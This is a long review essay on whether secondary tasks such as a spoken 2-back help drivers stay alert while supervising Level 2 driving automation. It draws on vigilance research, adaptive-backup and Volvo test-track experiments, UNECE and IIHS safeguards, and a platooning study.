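Participants detected a smaller share of the dangerous cars when cars came faster or when the side was unpredictable. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes, and was at best close to 88% even in the first ten. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second.

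False alarms fell as well, so part of the change was a shift in criterion. The practice drive may have caused this shift, because one in ten of its cars was dangerous and participants may have begun the main drive expecting more hazards than it contained. But sensitivity also declined, which a change in expectations would not explain.

The result only partly supports resource theory, which predicts a steeper decline when monitoring is harder. On average, the decline was largest with fast, unpredictable cars and smallest with slow, predictable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. It gives good evidence that more demanding monitoring leads to more misses, but only weak evidence that it wears people out sooner.

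Participants rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the middle of the scale, whereas the Tesla test drivers rated their workload low. Distress rose in every group. The ratings did not differ significantly between the easy and hard conditions, although detection did. The questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference. Drivers may also fail to notice when monitoring has become too hard for them, in which case they could not be trusted to stop a 2-back at the right time.

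### Memory loads on top of a watching task

The best evidence on giving a monitor a second task, as opposed to making the monitoring itself harder, comes from psychology laboratories. Helton and Russell (2011), in *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement*, tested 745 people, far more than any of the driving experiments did. Participants watched a stream of characters for a target, which Mishler and Chen describe as a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. At the same time, some participants did a verbal or spatial memory task, while others did a matched task that required no memory.

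The decrement was worse for participants with a memory load. Their responses slowed more over time, and they lost more of their ability to tell targets from other characters. Verbal and spatial loads both had this effect, so Helton and Russell infer that remembering and monitoring use the same central resources. On the underload account, the extra mental work should have kept people engaged.

However, the comparison group also had a second task, so the experiment shows the harm of holding things in memory but not the effect of giving a second task to someone who is only monitoring. A quiz or a conversation might still help such a person. An n-back is less likely to, because it requires holding things in memory.

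Helton and Russell's second experiment, published in 2013, used a spatial watching task with 304 people. Each participant also did either a verbal or a spatial memory task, and some had to hold the items in mind while watching. Holding either kind of item reduced sensitivity to the targets throughout the watching task. Sensitivity also fell faster over time in people assigned the spatial memory task, whether or not they were holding items in mind while watching. The faster decline fits multiple resource theory, since two spatial tasks should interfere most, and it suggests that a 2-back with spoken letters is a better choice than one with positions.

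Neither experiment used an n-back, but an earlier one did. According to *Rest is best*, Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004) paired a spatial watching task with two 2-back memory tasks. Twelve people saw pictures of wrenches and compared either the location or the colour of the open-headed wrench with the one two pictures earlier. Meanwhile, they had to report whenever an oval flashed further from the centre than usual. Over 20 minutes, their sensitivity to these flashes declined with the location 2-back but not significantly with the colour 2-back, although the colour version was harder.

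Seven of the 12 participants said they had used words to remember the colours, which makes the colour version the closer match to a spoken 2-back. People did this task for 20 minutes without a measurable decrement, which a supporter of the remedy could reasonably cite. But everyone was doing a 2-back the whole time, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed more ovals without one. With 12 participants, it could also easily have missed a modest decline. Helton and Russell's 2011 experiment, which found that a verbal load made the decrement worse, deserves more weight because it was much larger.

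Even an interesting task can impair monitoring. In *Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?* (Epling, Edgar and colleagues, 2019), 35 students watched words flash on a screen for five minutes and pressed a key for each living thing. In one condition they also listened to a story about a building fire, knowing they would have to answer questions about it. In another they heard the same kind of recording cut up and scrambled into nonsense. They detected 65.9% of the living things with the nonsense and 61.6% with the story. Detections did not decline over the five minutes in either condition, so the story reduced them from the start.

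As Epling and colleagues had expected, the story interfered less than memorising a list of unrelated words. A 2-back resembles the list more than the story, because the person has to keep rehearsing meaningless items. But reading words and listening to a story both use language, and watching a road mostly does not. The loss of about four percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how much a 2-back would impair a driver. The effect might be smaller because the tasks are less alike, or larger because the 2-back is harder.

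### Testing the theory with different kinds of break

*Rest is best* tries to answer the charge of circularity by predicting results in advance. In its second experiment, 521 students watched ovals flash on a screen and pressed a key when one appeared further from the centre than usual. They were interrupted after about three and a half minutes and resumed a little under two minutes later. In between, they rested, did a verbal or spatial memory task, watched for letters, or carried on with the ovals.

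Helton and Russell expected rest to help most, because it uses none of the resources needed to watch the ovals. They expected the verbal memory task to come second, since it is neither spatial nor a vigilance task, followed by the spatial memory and letter tasks in either order. They expected continuing to watch the ovals to be worst. The table gives the change from just before the interruption to just after it. Sensitivity is measured by A′, which is similar to d′ and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

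| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Verbal memory task | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for letters | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Spatial memory task | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Both measures followed the predicted order. Five activities can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which fit the theory, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a match by chance at 1.7%. The test was less severe than that suggests, because most people would guess without the theory that rest would come first and carrying on last. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain, and two of them fit the theory, so the probability of a match by chance is one in three.

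If lack of stimulation causes the decrement, as the underload account holds, it is odd that people recovered best when they rested. The resting students looked at a screen that occasionally showed how much time was left, which is hardly more stimulating than a memory task. Helton and Russell concede that the students may have daydreamed and that this may have relieved the monotony, but the result is still a problem for the underload account.

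The verbal memory task did no clear harm when people did it instead of watching. In the 2011 experiment, where people had to do both at once, a verbal load made the vigilance decrement worse. A driver using Level 2 automation must keep watching the road while doing a 2-back, so the 2011 result is more relevant.

### Rare hazards and bored drivers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that are far busier than supervising a car on an empty highway. Ovals appeared 50 times a minute in *Rest is best*, and words appeared 48 times a minute in Epling's study. Even in the slower version of Greenlee's 2019 drive, a car waited at a junction every 107 metres and a dangerous one appeared every 75 seconds on average. People may become overloaded in tasks like these, but bored when they supervise a car that hardly ever needs them.

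Resource theorists can reply that although hazards may be rare on a real road, harmless events are common, and a conscientious supervisor has to check every car ahead, merging lorry and faded line. This argument is convincing for busy traffic but much less so for an empty road at night. Researchers often don't report enough to show how eventful a given drive was. Cabrall and colleagues found that publications gave the rate of signals for only 21% of normal driving tasks, compared with 80% of the extra detection tasks that people did while driving.

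The comparison with manual driving is harder for the overload account to explain. A manual driver steers, controls the speed and watches for hazards, which is more work than watching alone. Yet the decrement is worse with automation, as Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) state in the title of *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Multiple resource theory is a partial explanation. Steering is highly practised and relies largely on ambient vision and the hands, so it may take little from the resources used to detect hazards. That would explain why steering does no harm, but not why removing it makes people worse at monitoring, which the underload account explains better.

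Distress and high workload ratings could also come from boredom. A person forced to stare at something dull for 40 minutes may get frustrated and have to work hard to keep at it, and would probably report both on a questionnaire. The falling heart rate and breathing that Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues recorded in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (2008) look more like low arousal than strenuous work. DeLucia herself, in Rice University's account of the 2019 experiment, suggested that drivers may grow complacent as they get used to the car driving, which is not a form of overload.

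Defenders of resource theory argue that if monitors failed because they slipped into a mindless routine, people who are absent-minded in daily life should do worse. In an experiment cited by Grier and colleagues (2003), absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding. Apparently they had to work harder for the same result, which would be strange if neither group was making much effort. Helton and Russell argue that the decrement depends on how difficult the task is and which mental processes it uses, rather than on using up willpower on a boring task. The different effects of verbal and spatial memory tasks support them.

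The theory also has to explain why truck drivers and air traffic monitors did better with an added task. Its defenders can reply that reading out the odometer now and then took little attention away from driving, and that clicking on aircraft was part of watching the display. Mishler and Chen observe that added tasks that worsen the decrement tend to be continuous and to load working memory. They also cite a meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues, in which people who used a phone while driving manually detected fewer hazards and had more collisions.

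These answers allow some added tasks and rule out others, but they do not explain why a brief question should improve performance rather than just do little harm. Resource theorists have doubted that it does. After Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that brief, rare mental breaks keep people focused, Helton and Russell (2012) replied with *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. In their own experiment, Mishler and Chen found signs of both depletion and disengagement, so a driver may be bored and short of attention during the same drive. A continuous 2-back would relieve this driver's boredom by using attention that is already scarce.

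## The view that the monitoring job should be changed instead

Adding or removing mental work may not help a driver who is both bored and short of attention. Some researchers therefore argue that designers should change the monitoring job instead of adding a secondary task. In their view, a job is badly designed if a person needs such a task to stay awake.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate a process because people make mistakes when they control it by hand, but then leave a person to catch the automation's mistakes. Designers should expect that person to make mistakes too, according to the summary of her argument in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019). Machines are also better than people at long routine monitoring, according to a comparison that Paul Fitts published in 1951.

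This problem is worse in driving. Merat and Lee, quoted in the 2019 survey, point out that automation handles the easiest driving, which encourages drivers to disengage, but leaves the hardest driving to them. Drivers may have to respond within milliseconds, but getting back into the task takes seconds. Adding an n-back doesn't change this division of work.

### Six ways to change the job

The 2019 survey sorts remedies into six areas, the most drastic of which is to avoid the supervising role. Banks and colleagues watched video of people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on the road and saw signs of complacency and too much trust. They concluded that drivers should keep control of the steering, the speed or both, or else have no part in the driving. A manufacturer that took this advice would go straight from Level 1 to Level 4.

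A milder change is to shorten the periods of monitoring. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, operators monitored automation better after it had temporarily returned control to them. The timing of the switches also matters. Scallen and colleagues switched people between manual and automatic control in cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that shorter cycles improved performance but made people work harder. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed over control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away. A period of manual control gives a bored driver something to do, as an n-back does, but the driver's effort goes into driving.

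Designers can also change how the driver experiences the role. Donald Norman, a writer on design, suggested that a car could control itself precisely but feel loose and wobbly, so that the driver would take more care. Mulder and colleagues tested a less deceptive version, in which the steering wheel pushed gently toward a course and the driver had to add force. Their drivers steered more steadily and performed more safely. The survey acknowledges that making a car seem worse than it is may be an unethical deception, and carmakers would be unlikely to welcome it.

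The fourth area is training and rewards. Lutteken and colleagues gave drivers virtual money for considerate lane changes in a simulated automated car, and the drivers became more cooperative. But many people who showed a vigilance decrement in the classic experiments were young, motivated and already highly trained, so training ordinary drivers is unlikely to eliminate it.

The fifth area covers ways to support the driver's thinking, usually by making the automation easier to understand. De Waard and colleagues found that about half their participants responded poorly to an emergency while supervising the automation, and recommended clear warnings when it fails. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers considered Level 2 more exhausting than manual driving or Level 3, and mainly wanted to know what the system was doing.

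The last area of research uses the driver's surroundings to show how capable the automation is. Price and colleagues varied how tightly a simulated car kept to the centre of its lane to indicate its capability, and drivers' trust changed accordingly. Drivers could judge the automation by watching the road instead of a warning light.

The survey does not classify engagement tasks. An n-back comes closest to the third area, which includes Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when demand is low. An n-back played for points would also resemble the fourth. Neither area fits well, because Mulder's wheel and Lutteken's rewards both concerned the driving itself, and an n-back is unrelated to driving. Occasional questions about the traffic would fit the sixth area better than an n-back fits either of these.

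Cabrall and two other raters independently classified the recommendations of 34 publications to see which areas other researchers favoured. For each publication, an area received one point from each rater who made it their first choice and half a point from each who made it their second, so the maximum score was 102.

| Area | Share of publications | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Under about 5% | 3 |
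| Shorten it | About 50% | 33.5 |
| Change how the driver experiences it | Under about 20% | 5.5 |
| Train and reward | About 50% | 23.5 |
| Support the driver's thinking | About 70% or more | 34 |
| Use the surroundings | About 70% or more | 32 |

Fewer publications recommended shortening the role than supporting the driver's thinking, but the two areas scored almost the same because raters so often made shortening their first choice. The classification is rough, since all three raters agreed on a first choice for only six publications, though that is more than chance would produce. Only two of the 34 publications were about cars. The low score for avoiding the role is weak evidence against that approach, because the researchers had searched for work on keeping attention or engagement "in supervisory control". People who think nobody should have that role are unlikely to write about how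 to perform it.

### Making the automation the backup

One alternative is to swap the jobs of driving and monitoring. The person drives, which always gives them something to do, while the automation watches the driver for long periods and steps in when their attention lapses.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested automation as a backup for 31 people who steered a simulated car and occasionally changed a CD. The automation took over the steering when an eye tracker found that the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and gave it back after the driver had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds. People stayed closer to the centre of the lane with this backup than without it, and rated their workload lower. The experiment also tested the reverse, in which the car steered itself until the driver looked away and then made the driver steer. The car's largest deviation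 from the lane centre was greater in this arrangement than with the backup, which is unsurprising, since it gives people control when they aren't looking. Some production cars similarly switch off their automation when the driver is inattentive.

In a larger experiment that added information about the road, *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 91 students used a desktop simulator for drives of under three minutes. Some supervised Level 2 automation, some drove with a backup, and some drove with no automation. Everyone also did an easy visual n-back, in which they saw a number on a laptop to one side and then had to report it. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle blocked it after about two. At the automation's speed, drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two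 for the motorcycle.

The simpler backup took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, steering to the middle of the lane and gradually slowing down. The version with road context also checked whether the car would leave the road within about one second or hit something within about five seconds. It took over only if the driver was looking away and it detected one of those dangers, so a driver glancing at the laptop on an empty, straight road kept control.

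| | Supervising automation | Driving with backup | Driving without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time visually distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| Score on the n-back | 74% | 36% | 44% |
| No response to a hazard | 16 of 52 | 3 of 102 | – |
| Collisions with a hazard | – | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |

The supervisors missed far more hazards, even though they had been told to correct any errors the automation made. Of the 13 people who kept a hand on the wheel, 2 ignored the tree, compared with 10 of the 13 who had their hands off. Keeping a hand on the wheel made no difference with the motorcycle, which 2 people in each group ignored.

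The two figures for missed hazards are not quite comparable. For supervisors, the researchers checked the records for steering or braking. For backup drivers, an experimenter judged whether those who collided had been trying to avoid the obstacle, but could not tell in five collisions. Counting those five as failures to respond would raise the backup figure from 3% to 8%, still well below the supervisors' 31%.

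The collisions are a more serious problem for the backup. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 to artefacts of the experiment. In 18 of these the system malfunctioned, and in the other 19 the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation. A backup that keeps control while the driver is trying to avoid an obstacle is dangerous, whatever the cause. A programming error had increased the time drivers had to look at the road before regaining control from two seconds to four, which was too long for them to avoid the motorcycle.

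Road context made the backup less intrusive, reducing the time under automatic control from 56% to 17%. When drivers could see whether the backup was on, road context also raised their satisfaction from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10. But 33 of the 45 collisions happened with the version that used road context, perhaps partly because the simpler version slowed the car much more often. The paper also reports that backup drivers spent significantly less time off the road than manual drivers, but the difference (4% against 7%) fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068).

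The experiment supports keeping people driving more than it supports this particular backup. Manual drivers did the same n-back, looked away about as much as the backup drivers, and hit nothing. Supervisors put the attention that automation freed into the n-back, and scored far better on it than the people who were driving. A spoken task would have left their eyes free. Since nobody supervised without an n-back, the experiment can't show how much the task contributed to the missed hazards.

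### Drivers who looked and still crashed

In three experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested whether keeping supervisors alert, with their eyes on the road, would be enough. They had 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, supervise a car on a test track. This car followed another at about 70 kilometres an hour and drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle briefly on a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

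| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief | None | Car braked for them |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | 5 |
| 3, first half | 30 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road | 7 |
| 3, second half | 30 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | 9 |

In the first experiment, drivers supervised poorly when nothing prompted them. All 30 drivers looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. Only six steered to avoid the obstacle, and one was asleep when it appeared.

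In the second experiment, a message appeared when a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or had looked mostly elsewhere for 12 seconds. If the driver did not look back, the message became more urgent and the car slowed gently. The warnings worked in that nobody looked away for more than eight seconds and nobody reported extreme sleepiness. But when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it, and 5 later hit the rubbish bag even though they had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds before impact.

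In the third experiment, the researchers explicitly taught drivers that the car would not detect some obstacles, and showed them videos of a driver having to brake or steer. They also reminded half of the drivers to hold the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 drivers still crashed, and holding the wheel did not help. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle they had looked at.

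Most of them had expected the car to deal with it. In these two experiments, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. They had apparently been influenced more by half an hour of faultless driving than by the class.

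Looking away still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The test track may also have exaggerated the effect of trust, because there was no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the car, and some drivers said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so it is unclear how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

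Even so, the result shows a limit to what any remedy for alertness can achieve. To avoid the bag, a driver has to be awake, look at it, realise that the car will not avoid it, and act in time. An n-back might help keep the driver awake, but it gives no information about what the car can do, so it won't correct a mistaken belief that the car is about to brake.

A supporter of engagement tasks could reply that drivers can look at the road without paying attention to it, and that those who realised too late may have been daydreaming. The experiments can't rule this out, since the drivers explained themselves only afterwards. But a 2-back could also distract drivers. Keeping the driver in charge of the steering is a more direct solution, because it leaves much less doubt about who has to act.

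### What the guidance and the rules rely on

The main international rules for Level 2 cars focus on where drivers look and what they do with their hands. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, requires the car to check that the driver has their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both. If not, the car must give distinct warnings, and it must come to a stop if the driver ignores them. The regulation acknowledges that monitoring systems can't yet directly assess whether a driver has mentally disengaged, which is the kind of failure an engagement task is supposed to prevent.

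The introduction to UNECE's regulation describes ways to keep drivers involved, but an engagement task is not one of them. Carmakers must also design these systems to discourage any activity that the rules did not already allow in manual driving, whether the car or the driver supplies it. A spoken n-back might be allowed, since drivers may talk, but answering it correctly would not replace the checks on hands and eyes.

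American insurers go further towards changing the job. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends that the driver share the steering and that the car never change lanes without the driver's input. It combines this with several kinds of monitoring and five steps of escalation:

1. The car shows a brief visual reminder.
2. It shows a more urgent one and adds a sound or a vibration.
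3. It uses all three kinds of alert.
4. It also pulses the brakes.
5. It turns on the hazard lights, slows to a stop, and locks the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

*Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021), the research paper behind this advice, warns that adopting only some of the measures could make disengagement more dangerous. None of the measures in the 2020 guidance is an engagement task. The closest is a suggestion that the car measure how quickly drivers respond to its reminders, but drivers would get these reminders only after their attention had wandered.

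IIHS turned these ideas into a test with time limits. For the top mark on reminders, its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) requires two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and a third kind or the start of an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. In the Volvo experiments, drivers had about three seconds once the obstacle came into full view. Reminders on this timetable can correct a habit of looking away, but they are too slow to help a driver who is looking away when a hazard appears.

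IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists 14 systems, mostly in cars from the 2022 to 2024 model years, and rates 11 poor overall, two marginal and one acceptable. A UK government review of 59 studies, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, recommends clearer displays, several kinds of feedback, driver monitoring based on bodily signals, and better training, which are also ways of informing or checking on the driver.

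### A role that is already on the road

The main objection to changing the monitoring job is that millions of people already do it. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 survey that strictly avoiding the role can seem "too academic" once automation is on sale, a complaint researchers had already raised about aircraft. They named Ford as a company that had chosen to skip the middle levels of automation, but two of the Level 2 systems that IIHS later rated were Ford's.

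The driver's monitoring role is also growing. In January 2026 a UN working group approved draft amendments to Regulation 171 and sent them for a vote in June. The amendments would allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself, together with stricter monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), Norway objected that this could bring Level 2 cars too close to automated ones. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

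If people are going to supervise cars anyway, they need help doing it. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that complacency is inevitable with the more advanced systems, so monitoring should develop into attention management, in which the car helps the supervisor stay attentive and refuses to run the automation if they don't. An engagement task could be part of that, but it would have to provide some benefit beyond reminders, which kept most drivers' eyes on the road in the Volvo experiments without a memory task.

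Designers can also keep the monitoring role and improve it. A carmaker can have lane centring stay on when the driver steers, which gives the driver a reason to keep taking part. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems good for this and none good for driver monitoring. But the rating requires only that the car let the driver steer, and the driver may still do nothing.

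## Does a continuous 2-back task keep drivers aware of the road?

None of the added tasks that helped drivers or monitors in earlier experiments was an n-back. In *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2018) had people do a spoken 2-back while supervising an automated car. They expected the task to reduce situation awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them, and anticipating what comes next.

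### Three rides in a platoon

A platoon is a group of automated cars that drive very close together and coordinate their movements. The 33 participants, aged 18 to 66 and recruited at the University of Southampton, sat in a full-size Jaguar surrounded by screens. Their car was third in a platoon of five on a simulated motorway. It travelled at 120 kilometres an hour, about ten metres (0.3 seconds) behind the car in front. The platoon overtook slower traffic seven times in each 40-minute run.

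Each participant made three runs, in varying order: one with no added task, one in which the researchers encouraged but did not require the 2-back, and one in which they required it. On every run, participants were supposed to monitor the road and intervene if a critical situation arose, much like a Level 2 driver. Heikoop (2017) reproduces the instruction sheet in *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment. On the sheet, the researchers told participants that in theory "you don't have to do a thing", but that an incident was always possible. No critical situation occurred, and participants could not have intervened in the simulator.

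Participants also had to think aloud. In every run, including the one with no added task, they alternated between two minutes of saying whatever was on their mind and two minutes of silence. This makes the run with no added task a poor stand-in for idle monitoring, since talking may itself keep people alert, as free word association did for Atchley and Chan's drivers. The experiment compares talking plus a 2-back with talking alone, so it can't show whether a 2-back is better than sitting in silence, which is what a bored driver on an empty motorway would probably be doing.

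### A letter every 15 seconds

The recording played one consonant every 15 seconds for 40 minutes without a break, or 160 per run. Drivers had to remember each letter for 30 seconds and then say it aloud.

Four letters a minute is very slow for a driving experiment. The pace gives drivers plenty of time to look around between letters but makes each letter harder to remember. Most people would remember the letters by repeating them silently, which is difficult while talking about something else. Eight letters came during each two-minute period of thinking aloud, so about half of the 160 came while the driver was supposed to be talking.

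Participants gave 64.3% of the letters correctly (about 100) when the task was compulsory and 41.4% (about 65) when it was optional. There were eight possible letters, so random guessing would have been right about one time in eight. Accuracy declined during the run in both conditions. The participants were new to the task, and Wheatley's drivers improved greatly with practice, so someone who did a 2-back on every commute would probably find it much easier.

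The optional score is hard to interpret because forgotten letters lower it, and deliberately skipped letters presumably do too. Skipping would count in favour of the optional task if drivers did it because something on the road needed their attention, but not if they were bored with the task. Heikoop and colleagues do not report whether the missing answers clustered around the platoon's overtaking manoeuvres, which would have been a useful check.

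### More mental work, but no lasting engagement

On the NASA-TLX, participants rated mental demand at 71% of the maximum in the compulsory run and 55% in the optional run. Overall workload differed reliably between all three conditions. So the task was still substantial work when people were free to ignore it, at least when they also had to think aloud.

The 2-back did not keep drivers engaged. On the short version of the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, engagement after every run was well below its level before the experiment, with or without the 2-back. Drivers first reported how they felt on arrival and later how they felt during the run they had just finished, so part of the drop may reflect the difference between starting something new and sitting through 40 minutes of it. The comparison between runs is more informative. Heikoop and colleagues single out one difference there, that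 the compulsory 2-back caused more distress than no added task. They describe the 2-back as mentally demanding but not subjectively engaging, which made it convenient for varying mental load in an experiment but is a serious drawback in a task meant to keep drivers engaged.

Heart rate depended more on how long people had been in the simulator than on what they were doing.

| Average heart rate (beats a minute) | | | |
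|---|---|---|---|
| By task | No added task: 74.6 | Optional 2-back: 75.5 | Compulsory 2-back: 76.4 |
| By order | First run: 78.2 | Second run: 75.2 | Third run: 72.8 |

The differences between tasks could easily be due to chance, unlike those between successive runs. However, the researchers lost 31 of the 99 runs to recording errors, so they may have missed a small effect of the task. One measure of heart rate variability, which tends to fall under mental load, was lower with the compulsory 2-back than with no added task, but the difference just missed the significance threshold after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.018, against 0.017).

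The 2018 experiment does not establish whether a vigilance decrement occurred, or whether the 2-back would have made it better or worse. Heikoop and colleagues suggest that the falling heart rate and 2-back scores mean drivers may have become tired and gradually lost their vigilance, but neither measures vigilance. The scores could also have fallen because drivers were fed up with the letters or had begun to give the road priority. Heikoop acknowledges in the thesis that a falling heart rate may merely show that people have been sitting still for a long time. In an earlier platoon study by the same group, heart rate fell from run to run even though drivers detected 95% of the cars they had to look for.

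### What drivers talked about

The evidence on awareness comes from what drivers said while thinking aloud. The researchers transcribed this speech, removed the 2-back answers, and analysed the rest with Leximancer, a program that finds recurring words and maps which ones occur together. Of the 990 possible two-minute periods, 895 were usable.

The program calculated two measures for each word. Relative frequency is how often the word comes up in the speech from one condition. Strength is the probability that a passage containing the word comes from a particular condition, so a word's strengths in the three conditions add up to 100%. "Overtaking", for example, had a strength of 48% with no added task, 30% with the optional 2-back and 21% with the compulsory one.

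The table gives the number of times some of the words occurred and each word's share of all the words the program counted in that condition.

| Word | No added task | Optional 2-back | Compulsory 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 352 (12.8%) | 242 (11.0%) | 121 (7.4%) |
| Driving | 165 (6.0%) | 119 (5.4%) | 69 (4.2%) |
| Road | 141 (5.1%) | 95 (4.3%) | 70 (4.3%) |
| Looking | 119 (4.3%) | 70 (3.2%) | 35 (2.1%) |
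| Overtaking | 77 (2.8%) | 49 (2.2%) | 32 (2.0%) |
| Lane | 69 (2.5%) | 51 (2.3%) | 37 (2.3%) |
| Letters | Not listed | 147 (6.7%) | 165 (10.1%) |
| Remember | Not listed | 67 (3.1%) | 87 (5.3%) |
| All counted words | 2,755 | 2,194 | 1,640 |

People talked most about the car when they had no added task, but most about the letters when they had to do the 2-back. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that the task's mental demand impaired situation awareness.

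The size of the effect is less clear, because people also talked less when they had a 2-back to do. The number of counted words was 40% lower in the compulsory run than in the run with no added task, and strength does not correct for this. A word that made up the same share of people's speech on every run would have strengths of about 42%, 33% and 25%, because people said more without the 2-back. The figures for "overtaking" are not very far from these. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were clearer for strength than for relative frequency, and that the difference in the amount of speech could explain this.

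The shares in the table are a fairer guide than the strength figures. "Lane" hardly changed, while "looking" halved and "car" fell by more than 40%. Part of the change occurs because talk about letters leaves a smaller share for everything else. If we leave "letters" and "remember" out of the total for the compulsory run, "road" and "lane" make up about as much of the remaining talk as they did with no added task, but "car" is still down by about a third and "looking" by about 40%. It seems that people did think less about the traffic, but that the strength figures exaggerate the drop. The researchers pooled the speech of all 33 people, so a few talkative participants could have had a large influence, and they report no significance tests for the speech data.

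Drivers may have talked less without being less aware of the road. Saying eight letters takes perhaps ten seconds out of two minutes, so the answers alone can't explain a 40% drop in talk. Some drivers may have gone quiet because they were rehearsing the letters, which multiple resource theory would predict, since both tasks need words and speech. That silence would be a side effect of the method, and these drivers may still have noticed a lorry drifting out of its lane. Others may have been so occupied by the letters that they had few thoughts about the road to report, which would be a loss of awareness. Heikoop and colleagues offer this as one explanation.

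Thinking aloud probably also lowered the 2-back scores and raised the ratings of mental demand. A driver who did the same slow 2-back without narrating the journey might find it fairly easy and have more attention left for the road. Heikoop and colleagues recommend a non-verbal mental task for future experiments. Such a task would interfere less with thinking aloud, but the experiment would no longer test the spoken task that a carmaker would be most likely to use.

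The speech is good evidence of what people were thinking about, because they were free to talk about anything. The 2-back seems to have replaced some thoughts about the traffic, as well as the daydreams its supporters hope it will replace. There is little sign that it made people feel less tired. "Tired" made up 1.2% of the counted words with no added task and 1.4% with the compulsory 2-back, although these figures are based on only 33 and 23 mentions.

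### Looking without seeing

Although participants' conversation strayed from the road, the eye-tracking recordings showed that they mostly watched the road ahead on all three runs, with occasional glances at the mirrors or dashboard. The head-mounted tracker often slipped, so the researchers could not measure how long people looked at particular things or how much of the time their eyes were closed. For the 20 people with good enough data, the side-to-side spread of their gaze did not differ reliably between the tasks, so the 2-back apparently did not cause tunnel vision.

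A driver who watches the road while remembering a list of consonants may look straight at something and not see it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, trace the idea to research on road collisions, in which drivers insisted that they had looked where a motorcyclist or pedestrian was but had seen no one. Their eyesight was not to blame. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, and in that time people can identify only some of the objects that are clear enough to recognise, though they feel they have seen the whole scene. What they identify depends partly on what they are looking for and what they expect, so a driver who doesn't expect motorcycles is more likely to miss one. Wolfe and colleagues think that the mental demands of a secondary task could increase the risk of missing something, even when the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are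 on the road.

Phone calls provide more direct evidence. In *Cell phone-induced failures of visual attention during simulated driving* (2003), people talking on a hands-free phone reacted less well when the vehicle in front braked, and were worse at recognising billboards afterwards. Eye tracking indicated that they paid less attention even to things they looked at directly. Wolfe and colleagues mention that some researchers suspect drivers in such cases see an object and then forget it. Forgetting could explain the billboard result, but it is a much less natural explanation for a poor reaction to a vehicle as it brakes. A phone call may be more absorbing than a 2-back, but these results show that a task can reduce what a driver takes in even if it leaves the eyes free.

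Drivers talked less about looking when they had the 2-back, so Heikoop and colleagues suggest that they may have been looking without seeing. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Nothing appeared on the road that a driver had to detect, so there are no hits, false alarms or response times. The researchers also did not use the standard method of stopping the simulation and asking people where the other cars were. They wanted to avoid telling participants beforehand which features of the road mattered, so they relied on what people chose to mention. Experienced drivers can keep track of the car beside them without mentioning it, and someone who says "car" has not necessarily judged its speed.

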